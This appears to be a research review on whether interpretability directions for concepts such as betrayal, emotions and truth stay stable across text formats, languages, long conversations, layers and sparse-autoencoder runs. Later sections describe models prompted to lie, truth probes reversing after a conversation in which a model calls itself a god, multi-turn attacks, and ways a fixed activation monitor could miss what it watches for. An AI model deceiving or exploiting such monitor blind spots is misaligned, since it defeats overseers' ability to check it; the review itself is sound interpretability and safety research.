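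Still, varying the topics doesn't remove Claude's writing habits, such as its recognisable vocabulary for each emotion. If Claude tends to show fear through trembling hands, the "afraid" vector will reflect the trembling whether the stories are about tenants or spouses. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors probably still reflect some peculiarities of the stories. They got similar results with dialogues, which suggests that the findings don't depend on the story genre, though text by human writers would be a stricter test.

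In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) used synthetic texts that express the same neutral sentences in different emotions, and human-written texts that included tweets, news headlines and Reddit comments. For each emotion, they compared a model's average activation on the synthetic texts with its average on the human-written ones. The two had an average cosine similarity of 0.83 to 0.94 in versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral.

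That is much higher than in Noël's experiment, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Averages over any two large collections of text can look similar if they include features common to all text. Showing that the agreement concerns emotion would require anger in tweets to match synthetic anger clearly better than it matches synthetic joy. Reichman and colleagues' classifiers are more informative. Using only the dimensions found in the synthetic text, they correctly identified the emotion of the human texts 39 to 47 per cent of the time, well above chance but far from reliable.

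### The "salty" example

Finding a part that stays the same across formats doesn't show that the model uses it. Opiełka and colleagues tested both properties with seven relations between words, such as opposites. The three formats were open-ended questions in English, the same type in French, and multiple choice in English. They built Concept Vectors from the attention heads that encode a relation most consistently, and Function Vectors from the heads that most affect the answer.

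The Function Vectors depended heavily on format. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from prompts with the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, while vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. The Concept Vectors grouped mainly by relation, but their average similarity within a question type was still 0.55, so they aren't completely independent of format.

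To see what each vector does, the researchers wrote prompts with two possible continuations. One such prompt gives three pairs of English opposites, then two translations from English into French, and finally the word "salty". Without steering, the model usually continues with the translations. It gives a probability of 49 per cent to "sa", the beginning of the French word "salé", and only 2 per cent to "sweet". Opiełka and colleagues then added a vector for opposites, built from separate prompts in one of the three formats, and recorded which tokens became more likely:

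| Source of the vector | Function Vector | Concept Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| Open-ended, French | "su", up 31, and "dou", up 27 | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, up 53 | "sweet", up 35 points |

"Su" and "dou" are the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", which both mean "sweet". The Function Vector from French prompts therefore seems to combine "give the opposite" with "answer in French". The Function Vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly makes the model open a bracket, because the answers in those prompts are letters in brackets. The Concept Vector favours "sweet" whichever prompt format it comes from.

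The vector might still represent only English opposites. To check, the researchers used prompts that mixed pairs of Spanish opposites with translations from Spanish into English. Concept Vectors built from English prompts pushed the model towards the Spanish opposite, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). The vector apparently carries the relation, and the rest of the prompt determines the language.

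Concept Vectors, however, generally have a smaller effect than Function Vectors when the vectors come from prompts in the same format as the test. They can strengthen a task when the prompt contains examples of the relation, but they do almost nothing without examples.

Function Vectors and Concept Vectors come from largely different heads, even when the comparison extends beyond the top five. Among the top 20 heads of each kind, no model had more than four in common, and among the top 100 the overlap was between 6 and 39. Opiełka and colleagues also took outputs from one format and inserted them into prompts in another, because using the same format for both steps might have favoured format-specific heads. They again found Function Vector heads and none of the top Concept Vector heads.

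The stable structure may therefore not be the one the model uses, and an engram is supposed to be both stable and used. If a betrayal probe worked in both stories and police reports, and ablating a different part of the model made the model worse at predicting Marta's reaction, the two results would be about different structures and couldn't be combined into evidence for an engram.

Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations. The Concept Vector heads might detect the relation and the Function Vector heads carry it out, or the Concept Vector heads might be a backup that has little effect while the Function Vector heads are working. In that case, removing the Concept Vector heads should have a much larger effect once the Function Vector heads have been removed.

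We don't know how far the split extends beyond this kind of task. The prompt first demonstrates an operation, such as finding an opposite or a plural, which the model then performs on a word. A model reading about Marta's tin gets no such demonstration of betrayal. The researchers also chose heads that encode all seven relations consistently, so they may have missed a head that is both stable and influential for just one of them.

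### How far does context move a word?

The experiments by Hu and colleagues concern single words, which makes them closer to the question about betrayal. For a word w in a prompt p, they measured the shift

φ(w, p) = r(w, p) − r(w, p₀)

where r is the word's activation and p₀ is the neutral prompt. As mentioned earlier, the leading direction accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the variance in these shifts. It would be easy to conclude that the shifts have almost nothing in common. But a principal component describes variation around the average, so the percentage leaves out any shift that all the words undergo together.

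Another measurement by Hu and colleagues shows that the shifts of different words have much in common. The mean squared angle between a word's shift and the central direction was between 0.43 and 0.75 square radians, which makes a typical angle 38 to 50 degrees. If the shifts had nothing in common, the angle would be about 90 degrees. At 45 degrees, half of a shift's squared length lies along the common direction.

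The half of the change that is shared across words presumably reflects the new prompt, for instance that the sentence is now about feelings. Subtracting the average over many words removes it, so it isn't a problem for a betrayal direction. The other half is particular to each word and can't be removed this way.

Abstract words have only a modest tendency to vary more. The rank correlation between a word's concreteness and how far its shift departs from the common direction ranged from −0.21 to −0.41 in the four models reported in detail. Concreteness therefore accounts for at most 17 per cent of the variation in rank and predicts little about any one word, such as "shame". Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less (−0.22 to −0.32).

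### Stable relations

The two-number example from earlier illustrates how concepts could move and still keep their relations to each other, as Hu and colleagues propose. Suppose that a new context turns every direction by 90 degrees:

| Concept | Old direction | New direction |
|---|---|---|
| Betrayal | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
| Trust | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Danger | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) |

The old and new directions for betrayal have a cosine similarity of 0, so a probe built in the old context would detect nothing in the new one. But trust and betrayal still have a similarity of −0.6 to each other, and the other pairs are unchanged too. The same is true in any number of dimensions. If the rows of R are the concepts' vectors, the table of their dot products is RRᵀ. Rotating everything by a matrix Q gives

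(RQ)(RQ)ᵀ = R Q Qᵀ Rᵀ = R Rᵀ

because Q Qᵀ is the identity matrix for any rotation.

Comparing such tables is especially useful for two different models, because their axes are unrelated. Hu and colleagues compared how about 300 words relate to each other within one prompt and, for each of 40 words, how 100 of its uses in Wikipedia relate to each other. Most pairs of models scored above 0.7 on both comparisons, so different models largely treat the same words, and the same uses of a word, as alike. They might all separate "betrayed a friend" from "betrayed his nerves", for example, though "betray" wasn't among the 40 words.

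The models' agreement reflects more than which words tend to occur together. It fell when the researchers assigned words to prompts at random, and the models agreed less with two sets of static embeddings than with each other.

Even the shifts follow a pattern that models have in common. Hu and colleagues predicted how a word would move in one model by using similarities from another:

predicted φ′(w) = Σ s_j φ′(w_j) / Σ |s_j|

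Here s_j is the similarity between the shifts of w and w_j in Qwen2.5 7B, and φ′(w_j) is the shift of w_j in the other model. For example, if the shift of "shame" in Qwen is similar to those of "guilt" and "regret", the prediction for Llama depends mostly on the shifts of those two words in Llama. In Llama, Ministral and Gemma models, these predictions were consistently better than ones made with shuffled similarities. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test also had shifts more like those of Qwen2.5 32B, the highest-scoring model (r = 0.78). The correlation with model size was much weaker and not significant (r = 0.31).

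Agreement between models given the same prompt doesn't show that either model stays stable when the prompt changes. Two models could both place trust and betrayal far apart in a neutral prompt and close together in a prompt about feelings, and still agree perfectly. Testing stability would require comparing the neutral table with the feelings table within one model. Xu and colleagues' results are encouraging, since the similarities they found among everyday objects hardly depended on which worked examples the prompt contained.

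Stable relations also wouldn't be enough for an engram, because a model's later layers have fixed weights. If the betrayal direction rotated by 90 degrees in police reports, an attention head that reads the old direction would no longer receive the information, even if the relations stayed the same, and some other mechanism would have to read the new direction. For one structure to work in many situations, a sizeable part of the vector has to stay the same. Relations are the better measure for comparing a model with another model or with people.

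### The same concept in several languages

Changing the language replaces nearly every token, so it is a strong test of whether a structure depends on particular words. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether models handle a concept separately from the language that expresses it. They ran Llama 2 7B on one prompt that translates "book" from German into Italian and another that translates "lemon" from French into Chinese. At a chosen layer, they copied the activation at the last token of the book prompt into the lemon prompt, a technique called activation patching:

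| Layer where they copied the activation | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle layers, the copy changed the language of the answer but not the concept, so at that point the last token already carries the output language but not yet the concept. When the researchers instead copied activations from the word being translated, up to about layer 15, the concept changed but the language did not, and the model wrote "book" in Chinese.

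These results don't rule out that the model has a German concept of a book and a French one, with a separate procedure for each pair of languages. Dumas and colleagues therefore averaged the activations for a concept over five different input languages. If an activation is the sum of a concept part and a language part, the average is

z_concept + average of the z_language terms

and the concept should come through intact. If the two parts are inseparable, the average should be a confusing mixture. In fact, the model translated the averaged concept into Chinese better than the concept from a single language. The same happened in the other models they tested, including Mistral, Qwen and the multilingual Aya. Llama 2 could even write a definition of the averaged concept, about as good as the one it gave when asked about the word directly.

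Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages gave no such improvement. This matches Noël's conclusion about tasks and framings, because in both cases only varying the right feature removes the unwanted part.

The words in these experiments were easy to picture, such as "book". Dumas and colleagues note that they didn't study concepts tied to one language, like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. Shame may fall somewhere between easily pictured words and concepts tied to one language. German has "Scham" for the feeling and "Schande" for the disgrace, while English uses "shame" for both. A model with a representation of shame shared across languages might connect it to only one of these German words.

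The common structure can form without English, although English dominates the training text of most models. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and studied them with circuit tracing. This method approximates a model's computation with a list of features, much like those of an SAE, and follows how the features lead to a prediction. The models used very similar features for different languages, and later layers turned these features into words of a particular language. Models trained without any English had the same kind of common structure.

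Single words may also understate how much languages have in common. One can measure the overlap between a text and its translation as

overlap = features active in both / features active in either

A preliminary experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) found that this overlap tends to be higher for the last sentence of a paragraph than for the first. For unrelated English and French sentences, the difference went the other way, so the features aren't simply becoming more alike as a text gets longer. The model seems to build up a fuller representation of the content as it reads. For Marta's story, the Portuguese and English versions should therefore be most alike near the end, when the tin turns out to be empty. (Whether the pattern keeps its meaning over hundreds of messages is a separate question.)

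Reichman and colleagues also found evidence that representations of emotions survive a change of language. Directions from the synthetic text matched human-written text in other languages about as well as they matched human-written English, with an average similarity of 0.84 for both in the base version of Llama 3.1. The distances between activations were somewhat more distorted for Hindi stories and for German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which are probably rare in the training text. The emotions included fear but not shame.

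Reichman and colleagues also trained a small network to push Llama's activations towards a chosen emotion. This raised the share of texts for which Llama named that emotion from 9 to 83 per cent in English and from 8 to 84 per cent in other languages. They trained the network specifically to make Llama give that answer, so the experiment shows that the emotion Llama names can be changed in English and in other languages, but not that Llama normally uses the same internal structure for all of them.

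*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* reports that Function Vectors extracted in one language improve emotion recognition in others. In the "salty" example, the vector from French prompts also carried the idea of an opposite into an English prompt, although it led to French answers. A change in the type of question can evidently be more disruptive than a change of language. In Opiełka and colleagues' transfers between formats, the most useful head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.41 when its output went from French to English questions, but by only 0.02 when it went from English open-ended questions to multiple choice.

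### A test for betrayal

These experiments are easier to reconcile if an activation for concept c in context p has three parts:

h(c, p) = v_c + u_p + i_cp

Here v_c is the component a concept has in every context, u_p is the effect of a context on every concept, and i_cp is specific to that concept in that context. Results from Noël and from Hu and colleagues show that i_cp can be large, especially for abstract concepts, so a direction found using a single kind of text is unreliable. The translation experiments show that v_c can be substantial for simple objects. These findings are compatible, and betrayal could plausibly be closer to either case.

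The three parts would be fairly simple to measure for betrayal. Researchers could collect the same set of betrayals as short stories, police reports, letters and multiple-choice questions, in several languages and by different human writers, along with matching texts in which nobody breaks a trust. They would extract a direction from each kind of text and compute the cosine similarities between the directions. If the similarities are close to Noël's 0.27, researchers can learn little about betrayal in general from a direction extracted from stories alone. The average of the directions from all but one kind of text should then detect betrayals in the remaining kind better than any single direction does.

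The researchers could also split each direction into the average and the remainder, and steer with each at the same strength. An emotion vector comes from the residual stream, so it could contain both a stable part and a separate part that drives behaviour. Different parts could therefore be responsible for its success at detection and at steering. If steering with the average makes characters in every kind of text react as if someone has betrayed them, the stable part can also drive behaviour. If only the remainder has this effect, and only in the kind of text it came from, the representation of betrayal is split in the same way as that of "the opposite of salty".

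## Do they keep their meaning as a conversation goes on?

A long conversation gradually changes the context, largely through the model's own replies. Suppose Marta's brother reappears two hundred messages after she found the tin empty. Emotion vectors track what is relevant to the current phrase, so we don't expect a betrayal reading to stay high throughout. But if the reading is high when he reappears, does it still represent betrayal?

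Nobody seems to have tested whether representations of betrayal, trust or shame keep their meaning as a conversation goes on. The most detailed experiments are about truth. They show that a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones can reverse after only a few exchanges, so that true statements score as false and false ones as true.

### Opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied Gemma 3 27B. They had a language model write yes/no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. This balanced the set, so a probe couldn't succeed by treating "No" as the correct answer. They gave Gemma each question twice, once with "Yes" filled in as its reply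 and once with "No", and recorded the activation at that word. They then trained a logistic probe on these activations to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

Let φ(q, a) be the probe's score, w · h + b, for answer a to question q. With a⁺ as the correct answer and a⁻ as the incorrect one, the margin is

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where the sum runs over all the questions. A positive margin means that correct answers score higher overall, and a negative one means that incorrect answers do. The constant b cancels, so the margin ignores any drift that makes all answers look equally less factual. Because it is a sum, a few questions can dominate it. Gaps of 1, 1 and −4 give a margin of −2, although two of the three questions are still the right way round.

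On questions outside the training set, the probe separated the answers cleanly when no conversation came before the question. The researchers then added a short exchange before the question. In it, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples follow, including one where the assistant says that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. The separation shrank after the announcement and reversed after the examples. A direction for ethics, built from yes/no questions about right and wrong, also reversed.

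This direction probably never represented truth. Post-training teaches a model to answer correctly, so the true answer is normally also the one the model should give, and a probe can learn to detect either property. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the general questions to the training data, so that the new probe had to use a direction along which correct answers score higher even when the model is supposed to give incorrect ones.

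### Two conversations

The improved direction still reversed in longer conversations, but only for questions on the conversation's topic. The researchers gave Gemma two scripted conversations, inserted as if Gemma had written them. In one, which they took from earlier work, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers tested Gemma with both general questions and questions on the conversation's topic.

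The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions on the topic became negative. The model's own answers changed in much the same way:

| Questions | No context | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
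| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The chakra result is the more convincing of the two, because philosophers could dispute the "correct" answer to whether a model has conscious experiences.

Several variations help to narrow down the cause:

- When the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side almost unchanged, the result was similar.
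- In a script where two language models argue about whether they are conscious, the readings swung back and forth with the side that was speaking.
- After a story about a civilisation inside the sun, which the user had requested as fiction, the readings hardly moved. A story about a language model called Gemma becoming conscious moved them somewhat more, but much less than the conversations did.
- At the end of the chakra conversation, the researchers added a turn in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for chakra questions moved a long way back, though not above zero.

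The change was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion one. Qwen3 14B also reversed on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance even without any context, so the longer conversations couldn't fairly test it.

The effect of steering can also change during a conversation. For this experiment, the researchers used the activation just before the answer and found a direction that makes the model say "yes" more often when there is no earlier conversation. Steering along this direction after the chakra conversation made the model say "no" more often to questions about chakras, but it worked as intended after the consciousness conversation. *Model vs. User* (2026) reports a less extreme version of the problem for values such as power and security. Steering often had a strong effect early in a conversation, which then faded,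 and with one method the effect reversed by the seventh turn.

### Meaning, estimate or role?

These reversals have at least three possible explanations, and only the first would show that the engram itself is unstable. The direction might have changed its meaning, so that a reading that stood for "true" at the start stands for something else later. The direction might still mean "true", but the model's estimate has changed and it now treats the claims about chakras as true. Or the model might be playing a character, and the direction tracks what is true according to that character.

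The results on the general questions are good evidence against a wholesale change of meaning, because such a change should also have affected the question about sound. The steering result is the best evidence for such a change, since later layers evidently responded differently to the same steering. But that result concerns a different direction, read at a different token, and it appeared in only one of the two conversations.

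Lampinen and colleagues favour the role explanation. The argument between the two models supports it most clearly, because a model that was weighing evidence should settle as the arguments accumulate instead of changing with each speaker. The other variations are less decisive. A replayed script contains the same claims and role as a live conversation, so the claims could change the model's estimate just as easily, and a sensible reader wouldn't revise any beliefs about the sun after reading science fiction.

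*The Assistant Axis* (2026), which tracks how far models move away from their usual assistant character, provides some independent evidence for roles. Models drifted most often in conversations about philosophy and in ones resembling therapy, and they generally stayed stable in coding conversations. We would expect such drift in a long discussion of machine consciousness.

But playing a role doesn't always change a truth probe's scores. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin. With only a prompt describing the character, the model always answered questions about its identity in character. Yet the probe still scored claims the character would have accepted, such as that the "luminiferous aether" transmits light, close to other false claims.

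Fine-tuning the model on answers in character raised the claims by just 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one. Training that caused emergent misalignment raised false statements that deny or excuse historical atrocities by 0.28.

The difference from Gemma might arise because Gemma repeatedly asserts the claims in its conversations. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) found that a model's earlier answers act as evidence for its later ones, and that removing a single direction in each of 22 models eliminated this effect. If the same effect occurred in the chakra conversation, a replayed script would work as well as a live conversation because the model processes both as its own words. The effect explains the swings in the argument less well, since both sides' earlier statements remain in the context.

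Sturgeon and colleagues also used two behavioural tests. In one, they presented a false claim as the model's own and then objected, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked questions whose answers depend on the claim. The model fine-tuned to play a character defended the character's false beliefs 14 per cent of the time and reasoned from them 35 per cent of the time. For the misaligned model, the figures were 56 and 82 per cent. Similar tests could help with Gemma, whose answers after the chakra conversation are all wrong, because we don't know whether it would defend those answers or use them in a practical decision.

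A further test would show the model the same conversation as a transcript of two strangers talking. The arguments would be identical, so a change in the model's estimate should mostly remain, but an effect that depends on the model's own role should mostly disappear.

### Fitting the direction again

Researchers can test for a change of meaning by fitting a new direction late in the conversation and comparing it with the old one. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) did this for a different concept, whether a question leaves out information the model needs to answer it. They trained probes on single questions and applied them to 423 conversations in which a user reveals the details of a task one message at a time.

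In the middle and late layers of three of the four models, the old probes scored between 0.20 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. The lowest scores were well below chance, so the old direction often pointed the wrong way. Probes trained on the conversations scored at least 0.925, and the new direction was 57 to 81 degrees from the space spanned by the old directions.

The new probes may work by detecting how far the conversation has gone, rather than because the concept has changed meaning. Messages late in a conversation are more likely to complete the task, so a probe can score well from that information alone. When Kamiński and colleagues compared only conversations at the same turn, the new probes scored about 0.80 on average, and a classifier that used only the words in the user's messages scored 0.79. A successful refit therefore doesn't prove that the original concept has moved.

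Results for other concepts are mixed. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) fitted a separate direction for agreement at each turn of a discussion and found that neighbouring turns had the most similar directions, as we would expect if the direction rotated gradually. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) found that the part of activation space relevant to a persona's attributes stayed in place, but the attributes became harder to separate in two of three models.

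The most encouraging evidence concerns feelings. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) built directions for four states, including sad versus happy, from replies to single questions. They then applied them to ten-turn conversations in eight models. To check that the directions still worked, they had each model rewrite its replies at 100 points, for example as happily as possible, and removed the instruction before measuring. The readings moved the right way for all 32 combinations of model and state, and significantly so for 31. Ten turns is far fewer than two hundred messages, but a direction for an emotion can evidently keep its meaning in a short conversation.

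Martorell and Bianchi also found that asking a model to rate its state shifts the reading by about three standard deviations, and that asking about the length of its last reply shifts it just as much. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that their questions could have had this kind of effect. For betrayal, it would be safer to take the reading while the model processes the story, before anyone asks about it.

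### Paths through a story

A reading can also change because the story has changed. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, studied such changes at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They gave Llama 3.1 8B short stories one sentence at a time. After each sentence, they asked how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was so far, from 0 to 10, and averaged over the model's probabilities for each number:

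rating = (1/10) Σ i · p(i)

In a separate run without questions, they recorded the activation at the end of each sentence. These activations form a path through activation space. In one story, the hero falls into a hole, finds frightened creatures trapped further down, and rescues them. The path for this story starts in a region for positive emotions, moves towards negative emotions, and returns. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* describes the possible positions as lying on a curved surface, with similar emotions close together.

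One linear probe per emotion predicted the ratings in new stories with a typical error of 0.09, or slightly less than one point out of ten. Each probe used the same direction at the beginning, middle and end of a story. This is consistent with an estimate that changes along a fixed direction, and it shows that a reading can change a lot while its meaning stays the same.

The arrangement of the six emotions in the activations also closely matched their arrangement in the ratings (r = 0.92). The probes' accuracy is weaker evidence about emotions in particular, because probes for a deliberately arbitrary set of concepts had an error of only 0.11.

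Steering moved the whole path towards the chosen emotion, but it also affected the ratings for related emotions. For instance, adding sadness increased the ratings for anger. When the researchers steered with a probe's direction at a single layer, later layers cancelled the change, so the researchers had to steer at seven layers together.

The stories were short and synthetic, and the training and test stories came from the same collection, so the results don't show that the directions would keep their meaning over a long conversation. Bigelow and colleagues also measured the emotion of the story as a whole, but following a betrayal would require separate paths for Marta and her brother. When she finds the tin empty, her path should turn sharply towards anger, while his might not turn at all.

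### Rotation from layer to layer

A direction can change between layers as well as between messages. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that early layers mostly separate true from false sentences along a direction that reverses when a sentence contains a negation. A direction that works with or without a negation becomes dominant only in the middle layers.

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, compared models prompted to be honest with models prompted to lie. For each instruction, they computed the difference-of-means direction between true and false statements at every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the honest and lying directions were roughly parallel when they first appeared, then diverged until they were nearly opposite. The pattern held across a wide range of the 156 lying prompts they wrote. It also appeared when the model had to agree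 with a user's mistake, and when it had to say whether an object was on another person's left or right.

The word "rotation" may suggest more than has happened. Let t be a direction for whether the statement is true, and o a direction for whether the model is going to answer "True", both of length one and at right angles to each other. The difference between true and false statements is αt + βo under honest instructions and αt − βo under lying ones. The cosine similarity of the two is

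(α² − β²) / (α² + β²)

This is close to 1 in layers where information about the statement dominates, 0 where the two kinds of information are equally strong, and close to −1 where the coming answer dominates. So the measured direction could reverse even if neither t nor o changes. If so, averaging the honest and lying directions would cancel the answer and recover t. Lampinen and colleagues did something similar by training on opposite-day examples, and their success suggests that Gemma still represents the truth while giving the opposite answer.

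Their longer conversations look different from these lies. Yang and colleagues describe a model that first represents the fact and then transforms it. In Gemma, the answers about chakras were already reversed in the earliest layers where the probe worked, about a third of the way through the model. That is weak evidence that the conversation had changed the model's estimate or role by the time it reached the question, and that it wasn't representing the truth first and then covering it up. (The two studies took their readings at different tokens, so the comparison is a rough one.)

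To find the cause of the rotation, Yang and colleagues averaged the outputs of attention heads under lying instructions and inserted these averages into honest runs. A few heads in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect on the answer, and inserting their averaged outputs also produced rotation. The researchers conclude that the lying and the rotation have a common cause, not that one causes the other.

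The path through the layers can also show whether a model is trying to lie. Using three directions across all the layers, a classifier distinguished honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie 90 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Its accuracy fell to 77 per cent with lying prompts it hadn't encountered before, and to 68 per cent with models playing roles such as a salesperson who gains from overstating a product's quality. The last result is still better than chance, but it is too unreliable to justify accusing a model of lying.

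### What a fixed monitor could miss

Developers can monitor a model by projecting its activations onto a fixed direction and raising an alarm when the score passes a threshold. If the concept's actual direction has turned by 57 to 81 degrees, the range Kamiński and colleagues measured, only 16 to 54 per cent of the score would remain. A monitor for betrayal could then miss it even though the model represents it as strongly as before. Lowering the threshold would catch more cases but also cause more false alarms.

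Probes trained on short texts can fail on longer conversations. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a probe on three-line versions of conversations to predict when a model would step in, but it performed near chance on the complete conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) also reports that probes perform poorly on long contexts and conversations with many turns. Training on full conversations should help, provided the probe doesn't just learn to detect their length.

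For danger, the bigger problem may be detecting it early. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) studied attacks in which users lead a model towards a harmful answer over several turns. Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to tell apart as the attacks progressed, possibly because the later messages were more explicit. A monitor built from the final turns would be least reliable in the early turns, when stopping the conversation would be most useful.

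Better training may not help if the model has taken on a role or changed its estimate. Suppose a user has the model play Marta's brother, who argues for an hour that the savings were his all along. The betrayal direction might keep its meaning and still give a low reading, because from the brother's point of view there was no betrayal. The monitor would then miss the betrayal it was designed to catch. Reading the middle layers might help if the model represents the theft before adopting the brother's view, as it does with facts when told to lie. Yang and colleagues leave open whether taking another person's social perspective works that way.

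Developers might also test the monitor during a conversation on cases with known answers, such as a story about a general who opens the city gates. Gemma would have passed the equivalent test after the chakra conversation, since its readings for general facts were still correct. The test would therefore have to include the disputed event. For example, developers could run the monitor on a neutral account of what happened to Marta's tin, both inside the conversation and on its own.

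## Do different tools and different models find the same structures?

SAE training starts from random weights, so two researchers who use the same tool on the same model can get different features. If only one of them finds a feature for betrayal, it is unclear whether that feature reflects the model or only that training run.

### One tool, many runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They then paired the features of two SAEs so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall, and counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity to its partner was at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 30 per cent of their features for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, and 42 per cent for Pythia 160M, with about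 33,000.

Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a typical SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these features had convincing explanations, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, but that we shouldn't treat its features as a complete list of those the model uses.

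Gerasimov and colleagues showed that averages like these combine two very different groups of features. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and calculated how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the other 95:

p_i = (1/N) Σ_k [max_j cos(e_i, e_j^(k)) ≥ 0.7]

Here e_i is the direction of feature i, e_j^(k) is the direction of feature j in the k-th of the N other SAEs, and the square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose one SAE has a feature for broken promises, and its best matches in four other SAEs have similarities of 0.93, 0.85, 0.74 and 0.52. Three of the four reach 0.7, so p is 0.75.

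About 52 per cent of features were stable, reappearing in nearly every run (p of at least 0.95), and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in almost none (p of at most 0.05). The remaining 38 per cent or so fell in between. The average p was 0.75, well above the 30 and 42 per cent that Paulo and Belrose found. This may be partly because these lists had only 16,384 features, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between longer lists.

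The stable features also contribute most to the SAE's approximations and GPT-2's predictions. Switching off unstable features made both only slightly worse, even when the researchers switched off four times as many of them to allow for their lower activity. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of automatic explanations for unstable features and 11 per cent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 and 32 per cent respectively. A feature for betrayal would have to respond to meaning rather than spelling, so it would more likely be stable, although nobody has looked for one among the stable features.

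Checking whether a feature reappears is also better than checking whether it has a plausible label, because even an untrained model's features can be given plausible labels. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on an untrained GPT-2, the stable group of features almost disappeared.

### Missing, or divided up differently?

A feature that doesn't reappear may still correspond to something real. The second SAE might have no way of representing the same information, or it might represent it with a different set of directions. A small example shows how the second case can arise. Suppose two SAEs each have three features for the same three-dimensional space:

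| | First SAE | Second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 2, −1)/3 |
| Feature 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (−1, 2, 2)/3 |
| Feature 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (2, −1, 2)/3 |

The highest cosine similarity between any feature in the first column and any in the second is 2/3 (about 0.67), so no feature reappears under the 0.7 rule. Yet both SAEs can represent every activation in this space exactly. If Marta's story has the activation (3, 3, 0), the first SAE represents it as three parts each of features 1 and 2, and the second as four parts of its own feature 1 and one part each of features 2 and 3. But if none of the second SAE's features had a component along the third axis, that SAE would lose whatever the model represents there.

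Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that much of the instability in GPT-2 is the harmless kind. The unstable features occupy a smaller region of activation space than the stable ones, and that region is nearly the same from run to run. They also tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it produces all the unstable features in GPT-2.

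A researcher who finds a betrayal feature in one run but not in the next should therefore check whether a small combination of the new features gives the same direction and is active when Marta finds the tin empty. The combination has to be small because 16,384 features can easily reproduce any direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

The settings of the SAE matter as well. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on Pythia 70M at each of three settings for how many features can be active at once. They called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other runs:

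| Features active at once | Features in regular use | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97% | 64% |
| 128 | 89% | 56% |
| 256 | 21% | 3% |

At the last setting most features had stopped activating, but even among those still in use only about 16 per cent were stable. An activation in this model has just 512 numbers. With 256 features available to describe it, many different lists of features probably work about equally well, so training does little to favour any one of them.

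The 64 per cent isn't directly comparable to the 52 per cent in GPT-2. A feature that reappears in 80 per cent of runs has a 0.64 chance (0.8²) of matching in both of two other runs. If it did, it would count as stable here, but it would still fall short of the 0.95 that Gerasimov and colleagues require. The matches seem genuine. The activity of matched features across tokens had a median correlation of 0.90 at the first two settings, while the next-best matches had almost no correlation.

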